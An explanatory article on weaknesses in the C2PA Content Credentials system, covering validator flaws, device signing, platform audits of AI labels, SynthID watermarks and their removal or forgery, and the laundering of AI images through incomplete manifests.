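Golaszewski and colleagues want the revocation check to be compulsory. They argue that published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than individual queries, since a validator that downloads a whole list does not reveal which certificate it is checking. The specification forbids signing tools to use such lists because they can be large and slow to download.

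Even a compulsory revocation check could miss some forgeries. Under the specification, a validator can still accept a revoked certificate if a time-stamp shows that the signature is older than the revocation. This is sensible when a key leaks years after a photographer used it honestly. But if a camera was flawed from its first day, forgeries signed before the revocation could still pass unless the issuer backdated it.

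### Time-stamps and expiry

The camera signs the claim, and the time-stamping authority then signs a hash of that signature together with the time. But nothing in the camera's signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without detection. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the time-stamp on a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original. C2PA's *Security Considerations* states that validation will detect tampering with any data stored in a manifest, which on a plain reading includes the time-stamp.

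Replacing a time-stamp can do only limited damage, because an honest authority stamps the current time, so the replacement can make a signature look newer but not older. Validators must also reject a claim if its trusted time-stamp is later than the signing certificate's expiry. Still, passing off old pictures as new is one of the most common ways to mislead people with genuine photographs, and the date shown in a validator appears to guard against this.

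The researchers propose putting time-stamped evidence inside the data that the camera signs, so that nobody could replace that evidence without breaking the signature.

Time-stamps also determine how long a credential lasts. If a signature has a trusted time-stamp, validators check whether the certificate was valid at that time, so the signature stays valid after the certificate expires. Without one, they check whether the certificate is valid today, so the signature fails once the certificate expires. C2PA's claim that manifests remain verifiable indefinitely therefore applies only to files with a trusted time-stamp.

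An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Other rules require two years for political advertisements and 25 months for some financial records. An archive could keep its files for the required time and still end up with credentials that no longer validate.

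C2PA's deployment guidance advises caution about content with missing or invalid credentials. Readers who follow it would be as wary of an official picture whose credential no longer validates as of one that never had a credential.

### Unprotected data and conflicting results

The standard lets signers leave some parts of a file besides the manifest out of the hash, mainly so that people can delete sensitive details, such as a location, after taking a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location unprotected in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, and a validator called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location.

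The image was still protected, so this failure is much smaller than signing an AI-generated image of a pug. But a photograph of a real flood labeled with the wrong city can mislead people as badly as a fake one. The researchers recommend protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to record deletions. In the meantime, validators could stop showing unprotected data next to a verified result. Validator makers could also show a visible warning based on the informational code that the specification already defines for files with extra exclusions.

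Validators also contradicted one another, in some cases about whether AI had made an image. The researchers exclude disagreements caused by different trust lists from their consistency goal, because validators with different lists should give different answers about the same signer. They blame the other contradictions on missing version numbers, rules that let validators ignore malformed fields, and weak certification.

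C2PA allows validators to give somewhat inconsistent results so that older software can still read new files. A validator has to support only one version of the specification. It may ignore features from versions it does not support and process the rest of the manifest, so it may miss part of a file's history. If one validator rejects a genuine picture, someone can cite that result to dismiss the picture, even if other validators accept it.

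C2PA's conformance programme ought to reduce these differences. It launched in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA says that approved products must demonstrate correctness and meet published security requirements, and it describes approval as an independent signal for buyers. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined a product's source code or how it worked. They also found no security requirements for validators.

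These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of C2PA's security work concerns the products that sign files. The researchers also tested an early version of the certification programme, which C2PA may have tightened since. But Adobe's Inspect and Verifieddit had both passed certification when they disagreed about the pug, and a certification scheme for validators should at least catch such a disagreement.

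### Devices that sign on their own

Nikon's flaw was a mistake in one camera's software, but Young and colleagues argue in their Microsoft report that a more general problem affects any device that signs files on its own. They conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders cannot produce high-confidence results, and that trustworthy capture requires a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a separate, protected part of a device's hardware that stores keys and runs code out of the owner's reach.

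Their argument depends on who controls the machine. In a data centre, the administrators of a signing service have good reason to run it properly, and outsiders cannot easily interfere. On a personal computer, the owner is usually the administrator and can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. The hardware can stop someone from copying the key but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it to put a valid signature on false assertions.

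Phones are better protected. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the built-in restrictions, shield an app from other apps and from the owner, and provide cryptographic evidence that the expected program is running unmodified. C2PA's *Attestation in the C2PA Framework* describes how an outside service can evaluate this evidence and return a verdict to include in the manifest. Dedicated cameras vary more. Expensive models, such as those news photographers use, are more likely to have secure chips than cheap compact cameras.

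Records of AI origin can be more reliable than records of capture, even though the technology began with certifying photographs and the people who most want a record are photographers with genuine pictures to defend. A company that generates and signs a picture on its own servers can know that AI made it, and Young and colleagues say that Microsoft could affirm the accuracy of such assertions. A camera maker cannot know what a customer has done to the camera or where they pointed it. The conclusion favors Microsoft, which sells cloud services, but the reasoning seems sound.

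Young and colleagues want cameras to keep signing. They point out that people in dangerous places often cannot use an online service, and they call for secure devices that work without one. They also recommend certificates that indicate how secure the signing device is, which could let platforms present signatures from poorly protected devices more cautiously. Since version 2.3 of the standard, the conformance programme has defined and enforced security levels for these certificates. When the report appeared in January 2026, C2PA had no guidance on how to display these levels, and the researchers expected confusion if every platform chose its own method.

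A security level describes only how well a product protects its key and software, but readers could easily take it to mean more. In February 2026 C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at its highest security level. The UMBC team found that the phone complied with the specification, but that its first version left important metadata out of the signed claim. Google later adopted some of the team's suggestions.

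### Photographs of screens

Secure hardware can make it harder to feed a camera false data. C2PA's *Security Considerations* describes an attacker who inserts an image between the lens and the processor, so that the camera signs an image it didn't capture. Signing closer to the sensor, as Apple's Reference Image does, gives an attacker fewer places to insert an image.

A camera that signs its photos can produce a valid signature for a photograph of a synthetic image on a screen, without any tampering. Every assertion in the manifest is true, so improving the signature cannot correct the viewer's false inference that the scene was real.

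Detecting that a camera photographed a screen takes additional evidence about the scene, such as the depth information that Sony's three-dimensional check uses. A completely flat subject is a reason to suspect a screen or a print, but posters, murals and documents are flat too, and a distant skyline may provide little usable depth. A depth reading is therefore more useful as evidence for a picture editor, who can ask what the subject was, than as an automatic pass-or-fail test. The editor can also ask for the frames taken just before and after, which are harder to fake convincingly than a single picture.

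### Which flaws C2PA can repair

Most of the problems described in the April analysis come from rules that C2PA could change. The table lists plausible fixes, most of them from the UMBC team or Microsoft, and the difficulties each would leave unsolved.

| Weakness | Possible repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Optional revocation checks | Compulsory checks that protect privacy | Forgeries made before anyone discovers the problem |
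| Replaceable time-stamps | Time-stamped evidence inside the signed data | Dependence on the time-stamping authority |
| Expiring credentials | A trusted time-stamp for every signature | Files from devices that stay offline too long |
| Unprotected data | A signature that covers the whole file | Errors that the camera itself records |
| Conflicting validators | Declared versions and independent audits | Differences between trust lists |
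| Devices under the owner's control | Secure enclaves and security levels | Photographs of screens and staged scenes |

C2PA has made some of these repairs. C2PA (2026) announced "stronger security" in version 2.3, saying it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. That version lets signers declare which version of the specification they used and clarifies how validators should handle responses to revocation checks. But both the declaration and the online revocation check are optional. Golaszewski and colleagues say C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4 (April 2026).

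Neither C2PA nor Adobe appears to have replied publicly to the analysis. C2PA's general position is that its specification may contain unforeseen flaws and that such standards improve with each version. That is a fair point about a young standard, but it is also a reason not to rely on the current version in court.

In every signature system, revocation can begin only after someone notices that a key or device is unsafe. Until then, even the strictest validator will accept the forgeries. Nikon's flaw became known about a week after the firmware's release because Horshack reported it, but a forger who found it first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

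A low overall rate of forged signatures could also be misleading. Suppose that cameras sign a million pictures and 100 of them are forgeries, so 99.99 per cent are genuine. If 400 of the million are publicly disputed, and 80 of those are forgeries, then a fifth of the disputed pictures are false despite their valid signatures. These numbers are invented, but forgeries are likely to be more common among disputed pictures, because people who go to the trouble of forging a signature will use it on pictures that matter.

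News organisations can avoid some of these weaknesses without waiting for C2PA. In May 2026, Canon began offering them a system for two of its cameras that issues certificates, adds trusted time-stamps and verifies each picture's history (Canon, 2026). The C2PA specification also lets a validator keep a private list of signers its user chooses to trust. A picture desk that knows which photographer has which camera can promptly remove a suspect certificate from its own list and phone the photographer about a doubtful picture. The public has to rely on the validator's default settings, which in Nikon's case meant that nobody checked.

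## Whether platforms keep and display credentials

The argument's third premise is that platforms keep credentials when people share files, and display them. Most people see pictures in a social media app, which shows them the platform's copy rather than the file that a camera or an AI generator signed. In the largest published test, platforms labelled about a third of the AI-made posts, and in a separate test of one video, all eight platforms discarded the credential. Labelling has since improved, but unevenly.

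### Four things a platform can do

A platform can read the credential in an uploaded file, keep it in the copies it serves, show a label derived from it, and let users inspect the full record. It can do some of these without the others. For example, it can read the credential, put an AI label on the post, and then serve a copy with no metadata. It can also read the credential and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

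Letting viewers inspect a file's record gives them the most information. Google Photos does this, listing the companies that signed the record, most recent first. The app distinguishes pictures taken with a camera from pictures edited with AI tools. It also shows a "may have been edited" message when a program recorded an edit but not whether AI made it. But people use Google Photos mainly for their own pictures, and they see strangers' pictures on social media.

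Few people tap a label to see the details behind it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), "AI info" labels appeared on Instagram users' screens more than a trillion times in 29 days of October 2024, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once per 17,000 appearances. Facebook's rate was similar. Fact-checkers may be among the few who tap.

Keeping the credential is technically harder than reading it. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform typically decodes it, shrinks it to several sizes for different screens and compresses each version again. The new files no longer match the hash in the manifest, even if nobody could see a difference. The software may also leave the old metadata out of the new files, which removes the manifest altogether.

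If a platform copied the old manifest into the new file, the hard binding would fail, and C2PA advises validators not to show people data from a manifest that fails validation. To preserve the history, the platform would have to sign a new manifest, as the newspaper's editing program did for the cropped flood picture. It would have to do this for every version of every upload, and it would be vouching for the result.

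C2PA's security guidance states that the standard does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest. Removal does the same damage to the record whether a platform does it by accident or a forger does it on purpose. The guidance suggests watermarks, fingerprints and online copies as ways to recover lost records.

### One video on eight platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora and confirmed that the file contained a credential issued by OpenAI. In October 2025 they posted it to eight large platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credential, and none gave users another way to see the data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to open. The note called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention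 AI.

Some of the companies had never promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would do so using Content Credentials. TikTok started that May, though MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024) noted that labelling might be gradual, since it depended on uploaded files already having a credential. Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. Snapchat appeared to have no ties to C2PA, and X, a member when it was called Twitter, was no longer one under Elon Musk.

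A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

Although the test used only one Sora video, platforms process uploads automatically, so a second one posted in the same way that week would very probably have lost its credential too. The test did not cover photographs, and the platforms may have changed their software since.

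Removing the credential also prevents other platforms from using it to label copies. Suppose someone makes a fake flood picture with ChatGPT and posts it on LinkedIn, which reads the credential and labels the post. A reader then saves the picture and posts it on Pinterest. Pinterest can read OpenAI's credentials, but if LinkedIn treats pictures as it treated the newspaper's video, the saved copy no longer has one.

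TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes a common industry problem, in which content loses its labels when it is re-uploaded or edited elsewhere. In response, TikTok started adding an invisible watermark to videos that people upload with Content Credentials. Only TikTok can read the watermark, so it can help restore a label when a video is re-uploaded to TikTok, but it doesn't help viewers or fact-checkers elsewhere.

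### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator has twice tested how often platforms label AI content. For the first audit, in October 2025, its journalists spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos.

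Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. This is hard to excuse, because each company runs both the generator and the platform and needs no one else's cooperation to label the content. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test on the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October. TikTok's low score understates its progress, because none of the content in the second audit came from TikTok's own tool.

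The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the caption and credit fields that newsrooms use, explained many of the failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta all used its vocabulary to record that AI had made a picture, but OpenAI and Google put this record in a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta put it in ordinary unsigned metadata. According to IPTC, LinkedIn seemed to read only the C2PA manifests and Instagram only the unsigned metadata. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

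| Platform | OpenAI content labelled | Google content labelled | Meta content labelled | Share of all items labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes | Unclear | No | About 50% |
| TikTok | Unclear | Unclear | No | About a third |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some | 14% |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67 per cent. A platform would get that score if it recognised the formats of two of the three companies and each company's tools produced a third of the items. But Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared, so formats do not explain everything.

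The overall scores are a slightly unfair test of the third premise, because they include Meta's content, which had no credential for a platform to keep or display. The failure to attach one belongs to the first premise. On the same assumption of equal thirds, LinkedIn labelled all the content that had a signed record, YouTube about three-quarters, and Pinterest and TikTok about half. Instagram apparently labelled none of it, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The few labels Instagram did apply seem to have come from unsigned metadata.

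IPTC recommends that generators write the statement in both places so that more platforms will find it. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lack only the will. The audit mostly supports this. LinkedIn could read both Google's and OpenAI's manifests, and Pinterest could read both signed and unsigned metadata, so the platforms that failed at these tasks had a competitor that could already do them. Indicator posted newly generated files, so the problem TikTok describes, that metadata is lost when people re-upload a video, cannot explain much of the failure.

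### How far the results generalise

Journalists chose the samples for both audits, and the percentages depend heavily on their choices. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools in March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100 per cent. If it had used only Meta's, LinkedIn and YouTube would have scored zero.

Instagram's result of 15 out of 105 did not come from a random sample of anything on the platform, and files from the same tool tended to succeed or fail together. A 95 per cent confidence interval that assumes random sampling, about 9 to 22 per cent, would therefore be misleading. The audit is good evidence that a particular platform missed a particular company's files in March 2026, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of the AI content in people's feeds has a label.

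That share could be lower, because Indicator used well-known generators and posted the files itself, whereas much of the AI content in circulation comes from tools that add no mark or has already lost its metadata on another platform. Automatic labelling is therefore probably less common in ordinary use than in the audits. The share could also be higher, because the audits mainly tested automatic labelling, and some creators declare their AI content themselves.

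The simple average of the five March scores is about 46 per cent. The three platforms with the largest audiences, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, averaged about 32 per cent, so a typical viewer was probably worse off than the overall average suggests.

No comparable audit seems to have appeared since March 2026. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have announced changes since then, but nobody outside the companies has published measurements of their effects.

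### Labels that do not come from credentials

By July 2026 TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion the previous November. C2PA (2026) reported the new total when it announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee, and praised the company's "early and scaled implementation" of Content Credentials. But the total combines labels from credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' declarations, and the earlier count also included labels from TikTok's detection models. Credentials might account for most of the labels or hardly any. TikTok could settle this, since it already tells viewers whether a label came from its detection systems, the creator or one of its own AI tools.

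The source of a label matters because each kind fails differently. A creator's declaration depends on the creator's honesty. A classifier, which is software that looks for signs of AI in the content itself, works without the creator's cooperation but misses some AI content and flags some content that isn't AI-generated. A label based on a credential is usually right, but it appears only if the credential reaches the platform. If most labels come from declarations and classifiers, a platform can label a great deal of AI content while provenance metadata contributes almost nothing.

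| Platform | Known sources of AI labels | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Credentials, watermarks, declarations, classifiers, its own AI tools | Seat on C2PA's steering committee, July 2026 |
| YouTube | Credentials, declarations, automatic detection, its own AI tools | More prominent labels, May 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Declarations, signals in files, automatic detection | Limits on unlabelled AI content, December 2026 |
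| LinkedIn | Credentials | Higher score in March 2026 |
| Pinterest | Credentials, unsigned metadata | Higher score in March 2026 |
| X | Automatic detection, in testing | Test reported in November 2026 |

YouTube has addressed the weakness that the Washington Post found in its display. It announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that labels on realistic AI content would move out of the description. The label now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the video itself on Shorts. Disclosures for cartoons and slightly altered videos remain in the expanded description, which seems reasonable because these videos are less likely to fool anyone.

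In May 2026, YouTube also began automatically labeling realistic AI videos whose creators had not said whether they used AI. Creators who think the system is wrong can change the label, but they cannot remove it if YouTube's own tools generated the video or C2PA metadata shows that it is entirely AI-generated. YouTube thus treats a credential as stronger evidence than its own detection system. This is a sensible use of signed metadata, but it works only on videos that still have the metadata when they are uploaded.

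Meta was further behind. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, published in March 2026, explains that Meta could automatically label only still images, using metadata in the files. Video and audio got a label only if the person posting them disclosed the use of AI or Meta's policy staff stepped in. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, was ruling on a fake video of destruction in Haifa that a Facebook page posted during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. The video received more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but Meta neither reviewed nor labelled it.

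The Board told Meta to attach Content Credentials to the output of its own AI tools and to make credentials clearly visible wherever they were available. Meta has since begun to attach them to images from its Muse agent. But reading credentials might not have helped with the Haifa video, because a very similar video had appeared on TikTok, and a copy saved from there would probably have lost any credential it had.

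On 2 December 2026 Meta announced stricter rules for Instagram and Facebook. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that creators must now label realistic AI images, as they already had to for realistic AI video and audio. If Instagram detects such content without a label, it stops recommending the post until the creator adds one or wins an appeal. Meta can also restrict accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Before publication, Instagram warns some creators that a file contains signs of AI use.

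Metadata may do the most good through these warnings, because they reach people who forgot to disclose. The warnings will do less about people who mean to deceive, because they can ignore them. Instagram can enforce the penalty only against content that it has detected, and the company admits that its systems miss some. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce the rules effectively, given how much deceptive AI content it has already failed to remove.

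Instagram's detection may also be unreliable. Three months before the announcement, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described users' complaints that Instagram had put AI labels on photographs whose backgrounds they had removed with the design program Canva, but left AI-generated images unlabelled. It suggested that Instagram was reacting to metadata or traces of processing. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) warns that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

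According to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026), X is testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. This approach may not involve credentials at all. Automatic detection may well produce more labels than credentials do, and legal duties that start in 2027 will give platforms another reason to add labels. But when a platform relies on its own detection, viewers get the platform's judgment, which they cannot check as they could a signature.

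### Photographs with a capture credential

The Washington Post and Indicator tested only AI-made content, so their results show whether platforms disclose AI, but not how they handle evidence that a camera took a picture. A platform could get a perfect score from Indicator and still ignore the credential on the press photographer's flood picture.

Platforms have been slower to display records showing that media came from a camera. In 2024, Google's *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* said the company was exploring ways to tell YouTube viewers when a camera had captured a video. In May 2026, Google announced that Meta planned to use Content Credentials to label camera-captured media on Instagram. SecurityBrief reported that Instagram would recognise photos and videos from Pixel phones and label them as authentic. "Captured with a camera" would be a more accurate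 label, since the credential cannot rule out that the camera photographed a screen.

If Meta carries out the plan, millions of Pixel owners could have a visible capture record on a large platform without taking any extra steps. Until then, a social media platform will probably remove the credentials a photographer attaches to her picture. An AI classifier can't replace them, because its best possible result for a real photo is that it found no sign of AI.

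## Invisible watermarks as a backup for lost metadata

A watermark hidden in a picture's pixels may survive when a platform discards the picture's credential, and in principle it can lead a reader back to the full record. The most widely used watermarks appear to show only that a particular company's AI made or edited the picture. This is useful, but such watermarks don't help a press photographer whose camera credential has been lost.

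### Finding a lost manifest

Suppose a social media platform resizes the newspaper's flood picture and drops the manifest that records its history. If the newspaper has watermarked the picture and put a copy of the manifest in a repository, as C2PA's implementation guidance describes, a reader's software can use the watermark's identifier to find that copy. C2PA calls credentials with this kind of support "durable" and has specified a common way to search several repositories at once.

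The recovered manifest contains the hash of the newspaper's file, but the resized copy has a different hash. The reader therefore has a reliable record of the original but no cryptographic evidence that the copy shows the same thing. Someone could have added a body to the water without destroying the watermark. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest and comparing it with the copy's fingerprint. If the fingerprints differ, either the picture has changed or someone has copied the watermark from another image. Matching fingerprints are weaker evidence than matching hashes because, as Young and colleagues point out, a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

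Software can also search by fingerprint alone, which works for pictures that nobody watermarked, including old ones. But somebody must already have stored the fingerprint and the manifest, and the search gets less reliable as the database grows. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. For example, if unrelated pictures matched once in a billion comparisons, a search through ten billion entries would return about ten false matches, and a person would have to sort through them.

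A repository can expose a substituted manifest as well as restore a missing one. In one of C2PA's examples, a man wants to pass off an old video of civil unrest as recent, so he replaces its manifest with his own. A news producer uses the video's fingerprint to find the original manifest in a repository and sees that its time-stamp is several years older.

| | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
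|---|---|---|---|
| What a positive result proves | A particular signer made these statements about this exact file | The content very probably carries a particular system's mark | The content closely resembles an item in a database |
| What it survives | Copying the file unchanged | Most resizing, compression and cropping | Format changes, compression and small edits |
| How it fails | Removal, or a signer's false statements | Heavy editing, deliberate removal, or copying onto another image | False matches, deliberate alterations, or no earlier entry |
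| Who can check it | Anyone with a validator | Anyone with access to the detector | Anyone with access to the database |

### SynthID and OpenAI's verification tool

Google introduced its SynthID image watermark in August 2023 and had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. One neural network slightly changes a finished picture, and another looks for those changes. Since the first network needs only the finished picture, other companies can use it with their own generators.

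Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID at Google DeepMind, tested a version that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 ordinary ways, such as cropping, compressing, rotating and adding text. With the detector set to give a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures, it found the watermark in 99.98 per cent of the altered ones. The best competing system found its own mark in 90.6 per cent. Even with every alteration at its most severe, SynthID's detection rate was 99.7 per cent. The developers were testing their own product and nobody was trying to defeat it, but the test roughly matched the conditions of everyday sharing.

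Recovering an identifier is harder than detecting a watermark. The tested version holds 136 bits, easily enough for a repository lookup, and the detector read 99.6 per cent of the bits correctly after the alterations. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct in only about 57 per cent of pictures. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures, and the test ran without the error correction that a working system could use. A picture can still be recognisable as AI-made even if its identifier is lost.

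On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, alongside the Content Credentials it already attached. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced a public verification tool that checks uploaded images for both signals. In July the company extended the watermark and the tool to audio. If the tool finds neither signal, its result is inconclusive, because the signals may have been lost or another company's model may have made the file. OpenAI gives the second reason in its developer documentation.

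At first each company's tool recognised only that company's output. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the site recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Meta and TikTok have their own watermarks and detectors. Finding no SynthID mark therefore rules out only some of the large generators, and only if the mark would have survived.

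OpenAI claims less for the watermark than Heise's article on the partnership, *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, which suggested that the watermark's identifier might restore an image's lost metadata. OpenAI says only that SynthID helps to preserve "a signal" when the metadata doesn't survive, and that its tool shows any C2PA data it finds. Someone who checks a ChatGPT picture saved from Instagram can therefore learn that OpenAI's tools were involved, but probably not when the picture was made or what happened to it afterwards. For most viewers the first fact matters most, so the watermark is a reasonable backup for AI disclosure.

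SynthID marks the output of AI tools, so it cannot back up a photograph's metadata, such as the camera's record of the flood picture. For that, the newspaper would have to add a different watermark or fingerprint and either maintain the repository itself or join one run by a group of publishers.

A surviving watermark also helps only if somebody checks for it. Hardly anyone taps an AI label that is already on the screen, and uploading a picture to a separate website takes more effort. Platforms could run the detectors on every upload. Gowal and colleagues expect this and designed their detector to be fast enough for it. Watermarks would then make up for the metadata that platforms discard, but viewers would still depend on the platforms to display the result.

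### Removing and copying watermarks

Some watermarks fail without expert effort. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reviewed the new detectors after the summer of 2026 and found that SynthID had missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also describes a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Neither test gives a general failure rate, but people often crop pictures before posting them.

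Research on deliberate removal is more discouraging. Young and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winning entry removed watermarks almost perfectly with very little loss of image quality. It used regeneration, in which a generative model redraws a picture so that it looks much the same but has new pixels. Young and colleagues also cite similar results for audio, and a November 2025 study in which AI image editing defeated watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortion. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek and colleagues report that other researchers have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

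None of these results measures SynthID's failure rate, and Google says it tested the system against weaker forms of regeneration. But Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, and say they aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Google can improve the detector at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their original watermark and any weakness in it.

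Removing a watermark adds little to the harm a forger can do, since generators that leave no mark are already easy to find. It leaves viewers no worse off than if watermarks did not exist. Copying a watermark onto another image can do more damage. If someone puts an AI watermark on a genuine photograph, a detector will wrongly identify it as AI-generated, and anyone the photograph embarrasses can cite the result. Nemecek and colleagues cite studies that achieved such transfers with openly available watermarking tools. Google tries to prevent them by making each SynthID mark depend on the picture that contains it. Young and colleagues judge that moving a watermark between images is difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning.

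A company can get some protection against forged watermarks by keeping fingerprints of everything it generates and rejecting a watermark on any picture it has no record of making. This requires an enormous database, and deleting old entries to save money would leave old pictures without this protection.

### The problem with a public detector

A public watermark detector lets readers check a suspicious picture without help from a journalist or a platform, but it also lets attackers test whether they have successfully removed or faked a watermark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack, because the attacker learns about a secret system from its outputs. In January 2026, Young and colleagues recommended that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

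Google widened access to its watermark detector in stages. In 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement offered access to early testers and a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. People could later ask Google's chatbot Gemini about an image, and since October 2026 anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account has been able to use the full detector. Simons complained that people without such an account cannot check a file. Google gave no reason for requiring an account, but doing so makes it easier to limit how many files one person can test, one of the defences Gowal and colleagues list.

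Opening the detector was probably right. The watermark could be removed even before then, and the EBU notes that internet users had already built tools that claimed to remove SynthID. A watermark that only its owner can detect gives the public very little. Opening the detector also makes it easier to measure what share of known AI fakes carry a mainstream company's mark. But the strong figures from October 2025 date from when only trusted testers could use the detector, and attackers have had more opportunity to learn from its results since.

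### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A validator checks the metadata and a watermark detector checks the pixels, but neither check normally uses the other's result. This allows laundering, in which synthetic media is given a valid provenance record that omits its AI origin. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that one image could pass both checks with contradictory results.

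Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta. They gave one set of copies an honest manifest stating that AI had made the image, and another set a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. Both kinds of manifest had valid signatures. When the researchers submitted both versions of an image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website, it reported AI generation for the honest version and human editing for the other, with no mention of AI. The website did not check for the watermark.

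The researchers proposed a joint check that reads both signals and sorts each image into one of four states.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | The study's name for the state | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | None |
| Yes | Yes | Verified synthetic if the manifest discloses AI, authenticated fake if it does not | 500 with disclosure, 2,000 without |

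The 2,000 images without disclosure included 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

The perfect score mainly confirms that Pixel Seal survives mild processing. The 3,500 images are seven versions of the same 500, and once the software has read both signals correctly, it only has to look up the category in a table. The experiment does not show how often the check would raise a false alarm on real photographs, because the researchers tested none. They also did not test the state they call "authenticated content". An AI image would be placed in that state if someone had removed its watermark or its generator had never added one, and the label would then be badly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that no joint check can catch a laundered image without a watermark.

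A validator that enforces C2PA's trust list would not report the misleading files as trusted, because Nemecek and colleagues signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves. Verify showed a warning that it did not recognise the issuer. The researchers argue that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction. That is true, but authorities issue those certificates to products, and an ordinary user of an approved editing program cannot write arbitrary assertions. The researchers did not test whether an approved program would produce the same omission.

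Its claim that the C2PA specification permits the omission is also too strong. According to C2PA's guidance, every standard manifest must record whether a program created the file or opened an existing one, and must give a source type, such as AI generation, for created content. The study's misleading manifest recorded only that someone had edited the image, so it was incomplete under that guidance. Verify still displayed it without warning that anything was missing.

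But a program can follow the guidance and still produce a record that doesn't mention AI. Suppose someone opens an AI picture that has lost its credential, adjusts the colours and exports it. The program correctly records that it opened an existing file and lists that file as an ingredient. It doesn't have to state a source type, and it may have no way to detect that AI made the picture. The record is accurate but incomplete, and most laundering by ordinary software would probably look like this. The researchers propose that signing programs check for AI watermarks before they sign, which would help if competing companies let one another's programs use their detectors.

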